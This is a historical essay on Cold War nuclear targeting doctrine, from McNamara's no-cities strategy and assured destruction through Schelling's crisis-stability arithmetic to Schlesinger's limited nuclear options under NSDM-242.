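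The objection assumes that an attack on bases would kill so many civilians that nobody could tell it from an attack on cities or would care about the difference. Figures from the Office of the Secretary of Defense in February 1962 support this up to a point. With bombs exploding at ground level, a Soviet attack on military targets alone would still have killed about three-quarters as many Americans and Western Europeans as an attack that included cities. An American reply against military targets alone would have killed about a third as many Soviet citizens as one that included cities, so sparing cities would have protected them more than it protected Americans or Western Europeans.

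McNamara had promised restraint only as far as it was feasible, and the Joint Chiefs had raised the same difficulty with Kennedy in 1961, so American officials had little reason to call this objection propaganda. But Soviet writers did not address the many lives that even limited restraint could still have saved.

### Making nuclear war acceptable

Soviet writers also objected to having any rules for nuclear war. Sokolovsky's team described the strategy as a suggestion to the Soviet Union on how to fight a nuclear war, meant to preserve capitalism. They accused American limited-war theorists of trying to persuade the public that even nuclear war was "not so terrible". Glagolev and Larionov wrote that refusing to "legalize" nuclear war was more humane than planning to moderate it.

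This was the most serious Soviet argument, and many people outside the Soviet Union have made it since. It rests on the assumption that leaders avoid war because they expect it to be terrible, and that they would take more risks if they expected less harm.

The Pentagon's estimates give a rough idea of how strong that effect would have to be. In the most favorable case, sparing cities cut American deaths by two-thirds, so restraint would save lives on average unless it made war more than three times as likely. With ground bursts, deaths fell by only a quarter, and a rise of about a third in the chance of war would cancel the benefit. Nobody could measure how much the doctrine changed that chance, so the calculation cannot settle the dispute, but it shows that the Soviet argument depended heavily on how well restraint would work.

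McNamara had already answered in the Ann Arbor speech that war might come by mistake, however terrible it looked. Wolfe thought Soviet writers ignored this problem. They insisted that only measures to prevent war should be discussed, which left no room to discuss a war that neither side wanted. Colonel-General Tolubko, deputy commander of the missile forces, wrote in November 1963 that the Soviet Union had no need to think about accidental war because its rocket troops had strong nerves. Two months later, *Red Star* quoted a missile unit commander who said some of his men had weak nerves and had asked for transfers.

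The Soviet government was more practical than its writers. In 1963 it agreed to the direct communications line with Washington, which would have been most useful in such an accident.

### What Soviet planners wrote in secret

American intelligence could compare the public statements with some secret ones. In July 1962, the month of Khrushchev's speech, the CIA (1962) completed a study of top secret Soviet military publications. It traced the growth of a doctrine of pre-emption, which means attacking because the enemy seems about to attack. In 1960 the publications only hinted that such a doctrine was needed, but by July 1961 they had virtually acknowledged that it existed. The official target lists in the publications gave priority to enemy missile launchers.

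Soviet planners thus gave priority to the same targets as McNamara, and were considering the kind of early strike that their government accused him of preparing. Even the published book ranked American nuclear forces ahead of other targets, because Soviet cities could not be protected while those forces survived. Wolfe found this doctrine "strangely out of key" with the public argument that counterforce could not work.

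But the Soviet version did not spare cities. Both editions of *Military Strategy* called for hitting military and civilian targets at the same time to destroy the enemy's armed forces, government and economy. The second edition also said that a nuclear war would require all the services to act "according to a single plan". Wolfe thought this might mean that no alternative plans existed, although another passage discussed the many ways a war could start. If there was only one plan, a Soviet premier who wanted to spare American cities in 1963 would have had about as little freedom as Kennedy had under SIOP-62.

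A list of priorities is also little evidence of what the forces could do. The few dozen Soviet intercontinental missiles of 1962 could have destroyed several American cities but not the American bomber and missile force, however Soviet planners ranked their targets.

Soviet officers sometimes named different targets to different audiences. On 22 February 1964 General Pavel Kurochkin claimed in *Moscow News*, a paper for foreign readers, that Soviet weapons could turn an aggressor's bases, launching sites and military centers to ashes. He did not mention cities. The next day *Izvestiia* published the interview in which Krylov, the commander of the missile forces, talked only about cities.

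The second edition also claimed that the Americans did not really intend to limit themselves to military targets and were planning to strike "above all" at cities, the economy and the civilian population. If Soviet leaders believed this, McNamara's proposal could not work, because a leader who expects to lose his cities whatever he does has, as in the earlier model, nothing to gain by restraint. The claim was convenient propaganda, but anyone who had seen SIOP-62 would have found it reasonable.

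Khrushchev would have given up his strongest threat if he had promised to spare cities. He threatened Europe both in public and in private. The CIA (1960) collected public statements in which he said the Soviet Union could destroy West Germany in ten minutes, Turkey in fifteen and Italy in two hours. In a private conversation during Kennedy's presidency, published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he called France, Britain, Germany and Italy "our hostages" and said that the United States could not attack without their consent.

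### French, British and West German objections

Some American allies also objected. Shapley writes that McNamara's troubles with the policy began with outrage in London and Paris, where officials thought Washington was trying to end their control over their own nuclear weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Europeans, especially the French, disliked the move away from massive retaliation. They wanted an attack on Europe to trigger the full American nuclear response automatically.

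France had the most developed case against the no-cities doctrine. A 1964 article, *De Gaulle's Force de Dissuasion*, called the retired air force general Pierre Gallois the chief architect of the French nuclear force. According to Theatrum Belli's *29 juin 1911 naissance du général Pierre Marie Gallois*, he had held since 1954 that a decision to fire nuclear weapons puts a nation's survival at stake and that only the nation itself can make it. He saw no middle ground between a peace forced on both sides and all-out nuclear war.

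On this view, a small country can deter a large one without matching it, by threatening more damage than its own conquest would be worth. Suppose Soviet leaders would accept 5 million deaths to control France (the figure is invented). A French force that could kill 15 million people would deter them if they thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that France would use it. The threat has to be against cities, because using the same few dozen bombers against Soviet bases would leave the Soviet Union with nearly all its weapons and France with none.

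McNamara had already called the use of such a force suicidal, and he was probably right that a French president would hesitate. But Gallois's position requires only a risk of retaliation that an attacker would not want to take. The French could also reply that if it was hard to believe a French president would sacrifice Paris to punish an attack on France, it was even harder to believe an American president would sacrifice New York.

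The French and American arguments conflicted directly over the American promise to defend Europe. McNamara's proposal might have made that promise more believable, because a president who expected American cities to survive would have had less to fear from keeping it. Gallois, however, maintained in the Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Pierre M. Gallois* (1986) that replacing massive retaliation with a more flexible strategy had weakened the American commitment, a view that de Gaulle and many other Europeans shared. A critic had replied to Gallois in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Gale of Monsieur Gaelois* (1963) that the United States cared enough about Europe to station an army there, and that the changes in strategy were mainly a response to new technology. The troops are good evidence of commitment, but they do not show what a president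 would do if the choice were between more fighting in Germany and missiles on American cities.

Britain shared the French complaint about independence. Under McNamara's plan both countries could lose control of their own weapons without gaining a veto over the use of American ones.

West Germany's problem was different, because it had no nuclear weapons to give up. A war in Europe would probably begin there, and McNamara was asking the allies for stronger conventional forces so that the fighting could stay non-nuclear for longer. A limited war might spare the United States but could still destroy West Germany, either with conventional weapons or through nuclear strikes on the bases there.

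Soviet statements gave the allies reason to worry. Khrushchev told Thompson in their July meeting that both superpowers would survive a war "to some extent" while Europe became "a death zone". Wolfe also noticed suggestions in Soviet writing that the Soviet Union might not attack the United States if the Americans stayed out of a conflict between, say, West Germany and Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union rejected mutual restraint when McNamara proposed it, but some Soviet writers were willing to consider a version that would have separated the United States from its allies.

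### Why a weaker power has reason to refuse

France and the Soviet Union had much the same reason for rejecting a rule proposed by a stronger power, even though they were on opposite sides and their forces differed enormously in size.

Suppose a strong country has 1,000 missiles, a weak one has 100, and each missile fired at an enemy missile site has an even chance of destroying the missile there. If the weak country fires all its missiles at the strong country's missile sites, it destroys about 50 and leaves 950. If instead the strong country fires 300, three at each site, it leaves the weak country with about 12 and still has 700 in reserve. In either case the attacker has obeyed the no-cities rule, but the weak country has lost nearly all its power to threaten cities, while the strong country can still destroy any city it chooses.

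The weaker country could try to keep its missiles by not firing them, but the rule would still let the stronger country attack them. The problem is therefore the permission to attack weapons more than the sparing of cities. A weaker power would have had less reason to refuse a rule that spared both cities and missiles. Schelling's reasoning allowed such a rule, but McNamara did not offer one.

Rejecting the rule also helps the weaker side before a war begins. An American president who expects to lose his cities has more reason to avoid war than one who expects to keep them, so a Soviet leader who promised in 1962 to spare American cities would have made attacking him less risky. Once war had started, refusing to spare cities could have led to the destruction of his own, and he might have been glad of McNamara's offer. It is therefore sensible for a weaker power to reject the rule publicly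 in peacetime and keep the option of following it later.

Khrushchev's speech and Sokolovsky's articles are therefore poor evidence of what Soviet leaders would have done in a war. The secret target lists and the talk of a single plan are better evidence, because a government has less reason to bluff its own officers. They suggest that Soviet forces of the time were not ready to spare anyone's cities. Even if a premier changed his mind, rewriting the war plan would take months, as McNamara had found with SIOP-62.

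The argument from weakness applies less as the weaker side catches up, and Soviet missile forces grew quickly in the second half of the 1960s. France never came close to matching them and kept aiming its weapons at Soviet cities.

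## The case for leaving cities exposed: assured destruction

McNamara began to back away from the no-cities doctrine within months of announcing it. By late 1963 he was defending the size of the American missile force on the basis of assured destruction, the ability to destroy an attacker's society even after absorbing its first strike. He had come to think that attacks on Soviet weapons would save fewer American lives than he had hoped, and his generals were using the doctrine to ask for missiles he did not want to buy.

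### An argument for more missiles

The debate over numbers began before the speeches. In his September 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara proposed a force that could hit Soviet bomber bases and missile sites while a protected reserve threatened the cities. He rejected two alternatives. A "minimum deterrence" force, able to destroy cities and little else, would not help if war began by accident and would weaken the American promise to defend allies. A force meant to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike would be expensive and might provoke an arms race. It would also almost certainly fail, because the United States had no prospect of destroying Soviet missile submarines at sea in a sudden attack.

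McNamara wanted 900 Minuteman missiles in silos by 1967, while the Air Force wanted 2,300. The services' combined requests would have cost about $10 billion more over five years, and he told Kennedy that the money would buy very little extra destruction. His tables only partly support this. In the middle case, either force would destroy 79 percent of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities, but McNamara's force would destroy 7 percent of hardened missile silos and the services' force 25 percent. An officer who took counterforce seriously could fairly point out that the services' force would destroy more than three times as many silos, and McNamara could reply that most of the silos would survive either way.

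General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, objected in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961) that McNamara, in his plan, claimed to reject minimum deterrence but then largely contradicted that intent.

In November 1962, five months after the Ann Arbor speech, the Joint Chiefs went further in a memorandum that the State Department later published. They agreed that no American attack could spare the United States from serious harm, but called a lesser first-strike capability "both feasible and desirable". It would let the United States attack first, substantially reduce the damage the Soviet bloc could do, and come out ahead. They thought the NATO allies would doubt American promises without this capability. They also wanted more Minuteman missiles, and complained that 100 extra ones could not replace the 1,012 air-launched Skybolt missiles they stood to lose.

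Shapley names the preparation of the 1964 defense budget as one of the doctrine's main problems. Under counterforce, each new Soviet silo gave the Air Force a reason to ask for one or two more warheads, so the requirement had no natural limit. The number of large Soviet cities hardly changed, so a defense secretary who measured his forces against cities could eventually say he had enough.

For the five years from fiscal 1967, the military services still proposed spending $50.5 billion on strategic forces, according to the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965). McNamara recommended $27.3 billion.

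### Soviet missiles became harder to destroy

McNamara also had a military reason to retreat. In mid-1965 the Soviet Union had 224 intercontinental missile launchers: 146 were in the open or lightly protected, and 78 were in hardened silos built in groups of three. Soviet engineers were by then building single silos so that an attacker would have to aim at each missile separately. The Pentagon expected 500 to 800 launchers by 1970, 460 to 650 of them hardened. But in the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), McNamara told President Johnson that the Soviet Union was deploying hardened missiles faster than intelligence agencies had predicted a year earlier.

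In August 1963 his staff had already calculated that by 1969 even 1,950 Minuteman missiles and $80 billion worth of added defenses could not keep American casualties below 30 million. Some analysts still hoped to save counterforce. *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970*, another Pentagon study, predicted that the planned missiles would do poorly against a hardened Soviet force, but proposed remedies that included more adaptable missiles, bombers that could search for surviving targets, and a thermonuclear land mine, delivered by missile, to stop Soviet crews from launching.

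### Kent's study of what protection would cost

Damage limitation means striking enemy weapons, building defenses or providing shelters to reduce the harm a nuclear war does to one's own country. In 1964 Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general working for the Pentagon's research director, Harold Brown, led a study of what each method could achieve for its cost.

In *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), Kent's team asked what share of the American population would survive if the Soviet Union spent x dollars on killing Americans and the United States spent y dollars on preventing it. To compare very different programs, they used the cost of stopping an additional thousand pounds of Soviet missile payload. They moved money between missiles, interceptors, submarine hunting and city defenses until the next dollar bought the same protection in each.

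Fallout shelters came first because they were by far the best bargain. For $5.2 billion, the country could have 240 million shelter spaces, which would save 40 to 60 million people across a wide range of attacks. Next came defenses against missiles and bombers. Spending $25 billion on them would raise the share of Americans surviving a 400-missile attack from about 52 to 77 percent, as long as the Soviet Union did not build more missiles in response.

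Striking Soviet silos was less rewarding. The team assumed that each reliable American warhead had a 60 percent chance of destroying a silo and that Soviet planners would choose the missile size that left them the most surviving payload. Under these assumptions, about 22 percent of the Soviet missiles would survive.

McNamara used this work in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a December 1964 memorandum to Johnson. He imagined that the United States had already spent $20 billion on damage limitation, enough for 54 percent of Americans to survive a Soviet first strike on cities. Another $10 billion would raise that to 62 percent, but the Soviet Union could cancel the gain with about 250 new missiles costing $6 billion. A further $10 billion would raise survival to 68 percent, and $5 billion of Soviet missiles would cancel that too.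 To guarantee that 80 percent survived, the United States would have to spend about four times as much as the Soviet Union.

These ratios rest on uncertain assumptions. The analysts priced Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers had built them, and McNamara acknowledged that Soviet leaders might not respond at all. The ratios are also a much stronger argument against trying to save nearly everyone than against more limited protection. By the same memorandum's estimates, shelters alone would cut American deaths in a large attack from 163 million to 120 million. McNamara gave shelters the highest priority in 1964, but a year later he recommended only an existing program to survey and stock them, at $184 million for the coming year.

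*Thinking About America's Defense* (Kent, 2008) credits the study with shifting American policy toward a secure ability to retaliate. But the study can only have reinforced a change already under way, because McNamara made assured destruction his main test in 1963 and the study's first version appeared in January 1964. Its real contribution was the economic argument that American cities should be left exposed because protecting them would mean an arms race that cost the other side less.

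### How much destruction was enough

The first version of the threshold dates from November 1963. According to the budget director's *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (Gordon, 1963), American forces had to be able, even after a Soviet first strike, to destroy 150 Soviet cities, 30 percent of the population (68 million people), half of industry, and the government and its military controls. A year later McNamara changed the figures to 25 percent of the population (55 million people) and more than two-thirds of industry. In 1965 he wrote that nobody could state the level precisely or needed to. By the end of 1966 he put it at roughly 20 to 30 percent of the population.

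McNamara offered no evidence about what Soviet leaders feared. He wrote in 1964 that the question had no precise answer, but that it "seems reasonable to assume" such losses would destroy the Soviet Union as a society. The Soviet Union had survived more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War, so a threshold of 55 million was at least well above anything it had endured.

The figures probably owed more to the distribution of Soviet cities. The 150 largest held about a quarter of the population and two-thirds of industry, almost exactly the 1964 threshold. Beyond them a planner would be aiming at smaller and smaller towns. The memorandum gives these estimates for one-megaton warheads exploding on Soviet cities, if few people had fallout shelters:

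| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths, in millions | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% |

Between 200 and 400 warheads would have met the threshold. Going from 400 to 800 would have destroyed only another 3 percent of industry, so the threshold was a sensible place to stop buying weapons, though it is weak evidence of what would have deterred a Soviet premier.

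The threshold also did not determine how many missiles the United States bought. Gordon pointed out that under expected conditions American forces could meet it in 1969 without any Minuteman missiles, using bombers, submarines and other missiles. He proposed slowing the program. *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 30, 1963* (Keeny, 1963) records that McNamara had already refused similar cuts.

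McNamara's case for a larger force rested on pessimistic assumptions, which Kaysen had attacked in October. In comments published by the Office of the Historian, Kaysen noted that the pessimistic case required six separate things to go wrong. Even if each had a 50 percent chance of happening, the chance of all six was one in 64. He suspected that McNamara had settled on the smallest force the military services would accept and then found reasons for it.

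### The targets changed less than the policy

Kaysen also compared McNamara's arguments from year to year. McNamara justified the missile force in 1961 by the need for controlled attacks on Soviet weapons, in 1962 by damage limitation, and in 1963 by assured destruction. The planned force changed little, from 1,987 long-range missiles to 2,163 and then 1,972, while the list of urgent Soviet targets shrank from 1,225 to 750. A government that had really switched from attacking weapons to threatening cities would have needed far fewer missiles.

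Assured destruction set a minimum for the force but did not call for bombing cities first, as McNamara made explicit in private. In the December 1964 memorandum, he told Johnson that if deterrence failed, firing everything at Soviet cities would be a poor use of the force. In the early 1970s, U.S. missiles alone could kill 105 million people after a Soviet first strike, nearly twice the assured-destruction threshold. He wanted missiles aimed at every Soviet bomber base and missile site as well. He added that if missiles had already struck the cities, bombers sent against military targets would kill about as many people through fallout as bombers sent against the remaining cities.

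McNamara no longer counted on the Soviet Union to delay attacking American cities, but he still wanted forces that could take advantage of a delay. The Department of Defense estimated that, with $30 billion spent on damage limitation, 78 million Americans would die if the Soviet Union hit cities at once, and 41 million if it waited until the United States had struck back at Soviet military targets. The delay had to last at least an hour for American missiles to make much difference, and eight hours for bombers.

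The war plan that Nixon inherited in 1969 still had options that left cities out. In public, however, McNamara had emphasized the threat of destruction. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, he insisted that an attacker must believe both that the United States could destroy it and that the American will to do so was "unwavering".

### Why exposed cities might prevent a war

McNamara accepted leaving American cities exposed, largely because protecting them cost too much. Other strategists thought the exposure could be useful in itself, because it might remove the reason to strike first.

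Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how mutual fear could lead two governments into a war neither wanted. A government that fears an attack has a reason to strike first, and its rival knows this and so has more reason to strike first itself. A small initial risk can grow this way. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* quoted by the blog Isegoria, Schelling described the worst case, in which each side expects to win by going first and lose by going second. War would then depend on "who first finds the suspense unbearable."

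Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Schelling concluded that, although terrible, a missile that can destroy cities but not enemy silos gives its owner no advantage in going first and gives the enemy less reason to panic. By the same reasoning, an accurate missile that threatens only other missiles may be more dangerous, even though it seems more humane.

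Schelling also showed that fewer weapons are not always safer. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he supposed that a country needed 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each enemy missile had an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country owned 200 missiles, an enemy would need about 200 to reduce it to 100. If it owned 400, the enemy would need about 800. Two countries limited to 200 missiles each would therefore have more to fear from each other than two countries with 400 each.

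### A worked example of a first strike

Schelling assumed in his arithmetic that each missile carried one warhead. By the mid-1960s, American engineers were developing multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which would let one missile send several warheads to separate targets.

Suppose two countries each have 100 single-warhead missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 0.7 chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at, independently of the others. An attacker that fires all 100 destroys about 70 silos and has no missiles left, while its victim still has about 30. Firing fewer does not help, because each missile fired destroys only 0.7 of a missile on average.

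If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can fire 20 missiles and put two warheads on each of the 100 silos. Each silo has a 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, chance of surviving both, so about 91 are destroyed.

| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 20 |
| Silos destroyed, on average | 70 | 91 |
| Warheads the attacker has left | 0 | 800 |
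| Warheads the victim has left | 30 | 90 |

The victim has more warheads left in the second case than in the first, and 90 warheads could still destroy dozens of cities. The chance that the attack destroys every silo is only about one in 12,000. A first strike would still be a disaster for the country that launched it, but the danger of waiting has changed.

The Pentagon's estimates of Soviet deaths allow a rough calculation of when a Soviet leader in a crisis would prefer to strike first, if he assumes that every warhead left after the first strike will hit a city. If he strikes first, the 90 surviving American warheads kill about 23 million of his people. If he waits and the United States strikes first, its remaining 800 warheads kill 94 million, but if neither side strikes, no one dies. Striking first therefore looks better to him if he thinks the chance of an American attack is above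 23/94, or about one in four. With one warhead per missile, striking first never looks better, because an American attack on his silos would use up the missiles that might have hit his cities.

One in four may not be a safe margin, because an American president would be making the same calculation and might take any Soviet precaution as a sign of attack. The Soviet leader would have to allow for that, so his estimate of the chance of an American attack might rise from 10 percent to 25 percent even if neither man wanted war.

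Submarines change the result because an attacker cannot find them. Suppose each side also has single-warhead missiles at sea that are too inaccurate to hit silos. These missiles survive any first strike and add to the deaths in both cases. The figures below are interpolated between the Pentagon's estimates. The last row uses the 656 submarine missiles that the United States planned to have by 1967.

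| Missiles at sea on each side | Soviet deaths if it strikes first, in millions | Soviet deaths if the United States strikes first, in millions | Chance of American attack above which striking first looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 94 | 24% |
| 160 | 52 | 100 | 52% |
| 656 | 90 | 115 | 79% |

With a large submarine force, striking first saves relatively few lives and makes the loss of about 90 million certain, so a leader would have to be nearly sure of an enemy attack before striking first made sense. The example leaves out the possibility that submarines are caught in port or never receive their orders, either of which would make waiting more dangerous again.

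City defenses would be most useful to the side that struck first. A defense able to stop 80 warheads would hardly matter against an attack by 800, but it would stop most of a retaliation by 90. In 1965 McNamara rejected an Army plan to spend $12.7 billion over five years on Nike-X, a missile defense system, though his objections at the time were mainly about cost and the likely Soviet response.

McNamara was less careful about missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). In 1965 he warned Johnson that accurate Soviet MIRVs, combined with a missile defense, could threaten America's ability to retaliate. A year later, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended MIRVs for 400 Minuteman missiles and for Poseidon, the new submarine missile. Soviet planners had good reason to see the American MIRVs as the same kind of threat.

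### Jervis's case for mutual vulnerability

The political scientist Robert Jervis later gave the fullest defense of leaving both sides' cities exposed, in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) and *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He argued that once both countries can retaliate after any attack, neither can protect itself by winning battles or by having more or better missiles, and each side's cities survive only if the other chooses to spare them.

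Jervis thought that governments that tried to escape this condition misunderstood it. A country that builds weapons to destroy enemy silos, or defenses to protect its own cities, may want only to be safer, but its rival sees a threat to its own ability to retaliate and builds more missiles. If both accept that they are vulnerable, each can be secure without making the other less secure, and leaders in a crisis have strong reasons to be careful and little reason to rush.

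This is a better argument than McNamara's thresholds because it does not depend on whether 55 million deaths is the right number. It still requires forces that can survive an attack, and leaders who remain in control and care about their own people. It is also of very little use once deterrence has failed, which was McNamara's worry at Ann Arbor.

### Immoral, and hard to believe

Assured destruction deters by threatening to kill tens of millions of people who have no say in whether their government goes to war. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared such threats to preventing road accidents by tying babies to the bumpers of cars. Drivers might become so careful that no baby was hurt, but it would still be wrong to treat the babies this way.

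Defenders reply that a threat nobody carries out kills no one, and that giving it up might make war more likely. That is a serious answer, but it means the policy is moral only if it never fails. Ramsey's objection also applies to the no-cities doctrine, because its reserve force held the same people hostage, although the doctrine gave their government a chance to save them after war had begun.

The other objection is that an enemy might not believe the threat. If the Soviet Union destroyed many American missiles but left the cities standing, a president who answered by destroying Moscow would face the same risk of suicide that McNamara had warned the French about. A larger force does not remove that risk if the enemy can still retaliate. The threat is even less believable when a president makes it on behalf of an ally, as the French had pointed out.

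Jervis answered, much as Gallois did in his case for the French force, that deterrence does not require retaliation to be certain. This argument is persuasive for an invasion or an attack on American soil, but weaker for smaller moves, where an attacker might think the chance of nuclear retaliation is close to zero. James Schlesinger made that weakness central to his criticism of assured destruction when he became defense secretary in 1973.

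## The return of limited nuclear options after 1974

Schlesinger thought a president needed options "other than suicide or surrender", a phrase from his March 1974 annual report reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options*. Without them, a president facing a limited Soviet attack could either launch a massive strike, which would bring another in return, or do nothing. Limited nuclear options, prepared plans for strikes much smaller than a full attack, would give the president a response between these extremes. They also revived McNamara's hope that a nuclear war might end before it reached the cities.

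### The case for smaller strikes

Part of the case for limited options was moral. In August 1973 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told officials that it was "the height of immorality" to leave a president no option except killing 80 million people, according to *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005). He slightly overstated the problem, because the war plan already had options that left cities out. But the smallest of its five options used about 2,500 warheads, and a Soviet leader under attack would probably not have recognized it as limited.

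In *Nuclear Policy*, Kissinger also reminded Nixon that the Joint Chiefs had designed the existing options when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. Now that the two were roughly equal, he argued, the idea of winning an unlimited exchange had become "increasingly irrational", and an enemy might not believe that a president would start one.

A smaller threat might deter better than a larger one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Soviet leaders are thinking of seizing part of northern Norway. If the only American response is an attack that would kill 80 million of their people and lead to the destruction of American cities, they may think it has a one in 2,000 chance of happening, which gives 40,000 expected deaths. A limited strike on the invading army and its bases might kill 200,000 people, and they may think it has a 30 percent chance of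 happening, which gives 60,000 expected deaths. By this measure the limited strike is the stronger deterrent, although it would kill 400 times fewer people.

If the limited strike has a one-in-ten chance of growing into the full attack, that risk adds 2.4 million expected deaths, 40 times as many as the strike itself. Nearly all the deterrence therefore comes from the danger of losing control, which advocates of limited options wanted to reduce. The more they reduced it, the less an enemy had to fear from a limited strike, although a president who expected to keep control would also be more willing to order one.

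Some officials doubted the idea of limited nuclear options. At a meeting in May 1969, R. Jack Smith of the CIA called a limited Soviet missile attack on the United States the "least likely contingency". In December 1973 the State Department's planning staff warned Kissinger in a paper that the new thinking might weaken deterrence and make leaders overconfident about using nuclear weapons in many kinds of crisis. Kissinger wrote on the paper that it was good but that he disagreed with much of it.

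### The Foster panel

In early 1972 Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, to lead a panel on whether the war plans gave a president enough flexibility. Kissinger's staff summarized the panel's draft for him that July in *DOD Strategic Targeting Study Briefing* (1972). According to their summary, the existing policy aimed to win a nuclear war by destroying the enemy's forces, whereas Foster's panel wanted to stop the war quickly and at a low level of destruction.

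The panel proposed four major attacks, much like the existing ones, and 12 smaller "selected" attacks. One selected attack would hit the Soviet nuclear forces that threatened the United States, and others would hit Soviet air defenses or targets in a war at sea. A special staff would prepare still smaller options, some during a crisis. A president could use withholds to trim the selected and major attacks, for example by removing every target close to a large city.

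To build a reserve like McNamara's, the panel also gave cities and industry first priority when allocating American weapons, even though the plan was meant to spare them. Planners would assign the weapons most likely to survive, probably submarine missiles, to urban targets and then hold those weapons back. When the United States was retaliating, hardened missile silos had the lowest priority, presumably because many of them would already be empty.

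McNamara had wanted his first strikes to destroy as many Soviet nuclear weapons as possible. Foster largely gave up that aim. In 1973 he led a wider government review that Kissinger had requested in National Security Study Memorandum 169 (NSSM 169). In the Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, his group concluded that attacks on Soviet nuclear forces offered "little confidence of holding damage to a low level." It proposed to limit damage mainly by bargaining, an approach closer to Schelling's than to McNamara's. The United States would keep its strikes within boundaries an enemy could recognize, and would leave Soviet leaders the radars and communications they needed to see those boundaries and negotiate.

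The group drew on five case studies of local wars, including some in which the United States would use nuclear weapons first. It judged that escalation would be harder to control if an attack was large, struck a superpower's own territory or targeted its strategic forces. The opening strikes in McNamara's 1962 strategy would have met all three conditions.

The group was less sure about Europe. Separate options for fighting with the weapons based there might lead the allies to think that Washington planned to keep its own missiles and cities out of the war. West German officials had worried about this in McNamara's time.

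### Schlesinger's announcement and NSDM-242

Schlesinger described the new policy to reporters in January 1974, before Nixon formally approved it by signing National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242) on 17 January. Kissinger had meant to keep the directive secret and to present any change as a refinement, but the press covered Schlesinger's remarks heavily and soon called the policy the Schlesinger Doctrine.

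Burr notes that Schlesinger himself emphasized counterforce, and many people concluded that he wanted new missiles to destroy Soviet silos. Pentagon officials later replied that the new options had required no new weapons, which was true of the options they had written. But the suspicion had some basis, because in June 1972, while still running the Atomic Energy Commission, Schlesinger had argued that limited strikes would be possible only if American missiles became accurate enough to destroy hardened targets.

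Under NSDM-242, the United States would try to end a nuclear war early and "at the lowest level of conflict feasible", according to *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options*, a recent article that argues for reviving the idea. American forces would make limited strikes, hold other valuable targets hostage, and give the enemy chances to reconsider. If that failed, they would destroy whatever the Soviet Union needed to recover as a major power. Kissinger told Nixon that this replaced the "wholesale destruction" of forces, people and industry, but he never explained how the United States could destroy an economy without killing its workers.

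Schlesinger turned the directive into detailed instructions that April. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974) set out what planners could strike in each kind of attack. The first selected option, against Soviet nuclear forces that threatened the United States, covered missile sites, submarine bases, bomber bases and weapon stores, and prohibited urban targets. The main attack on Soviet military forces included urban targets, but the president could leave them out. The largest attack added industry and political leadership, with no option to leave out cities.

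Schlesinger wrote that he did not intend to target the "civilian population per se". Planners could not choose housing as a target, although he expected the attacks to destroy much of it. But they had to plan for moderate damage to about 70 percent of the economic base that supported the Soviet war effort, and most of that was in cities. Foster's group had admitted in 1973 that attacks on such targets would unavoidably kill many people.

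The guidance was also inconsistent about Soviet leaders. One passage required options that spared their headquarters and warning sensors, so that they could see that an attack was limited and restrain their forces. But the first selected option listed both as targets. A president could exempt them when giving the order, but he would have had to remember to do so, possibly within minutes.

### How planners turned guidance into options

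Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, described the planning process in a report of August 1977. Brzezinski, in *Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*, passed it on to the president. (Zbigniew Brzezinski was Carter's national security adviser.)

The president set the aims, as Nixon had in NSDM-242. The defense secretary translated them into targeting guidance, and the Joint Chiefs added detailed instructions. A joint staff at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Omaha then matched weapons to targets for the major and selected attacks, which made up the new SIOP. Commanders in Europe, the Pacific and elsewhere wrote the smaller plans, which were limited options against fixed targets such as airfields and regional options against advancing armies. The Joint Chiefs reviewed those plans and kept them outside the SIOP. The first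 SIOP written under NSDM-242 took effect in January 1976, two years after Nixon signed the directive.

The small options gave planners the most trouble. Planners could calculate how many warheads it would take to close an airfield, but not how many it would take to persuade the Soviet leadership to stop fighting, because that depends on what started the war and what each side wants from it. Brown reported that commanders had therefore designed most of their options for military usefulness and had made little progress on the political side. Officials played out imaginary crises in the Middle East and northeast Asia to learn more. They found these exercises useful but still had no workable way to combine diplomacy with nuclear strikes as a crisis unfolded.

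The size of a limited strike was another problem. General John Meyer, who commanded SAC, doubted in 1973 that Soviet leaders would see an attack as limited if it involved more than a few missiles. Yet a few missiles might do too little to halt an invasion, so there may have been no size that would both look limited and be effective.

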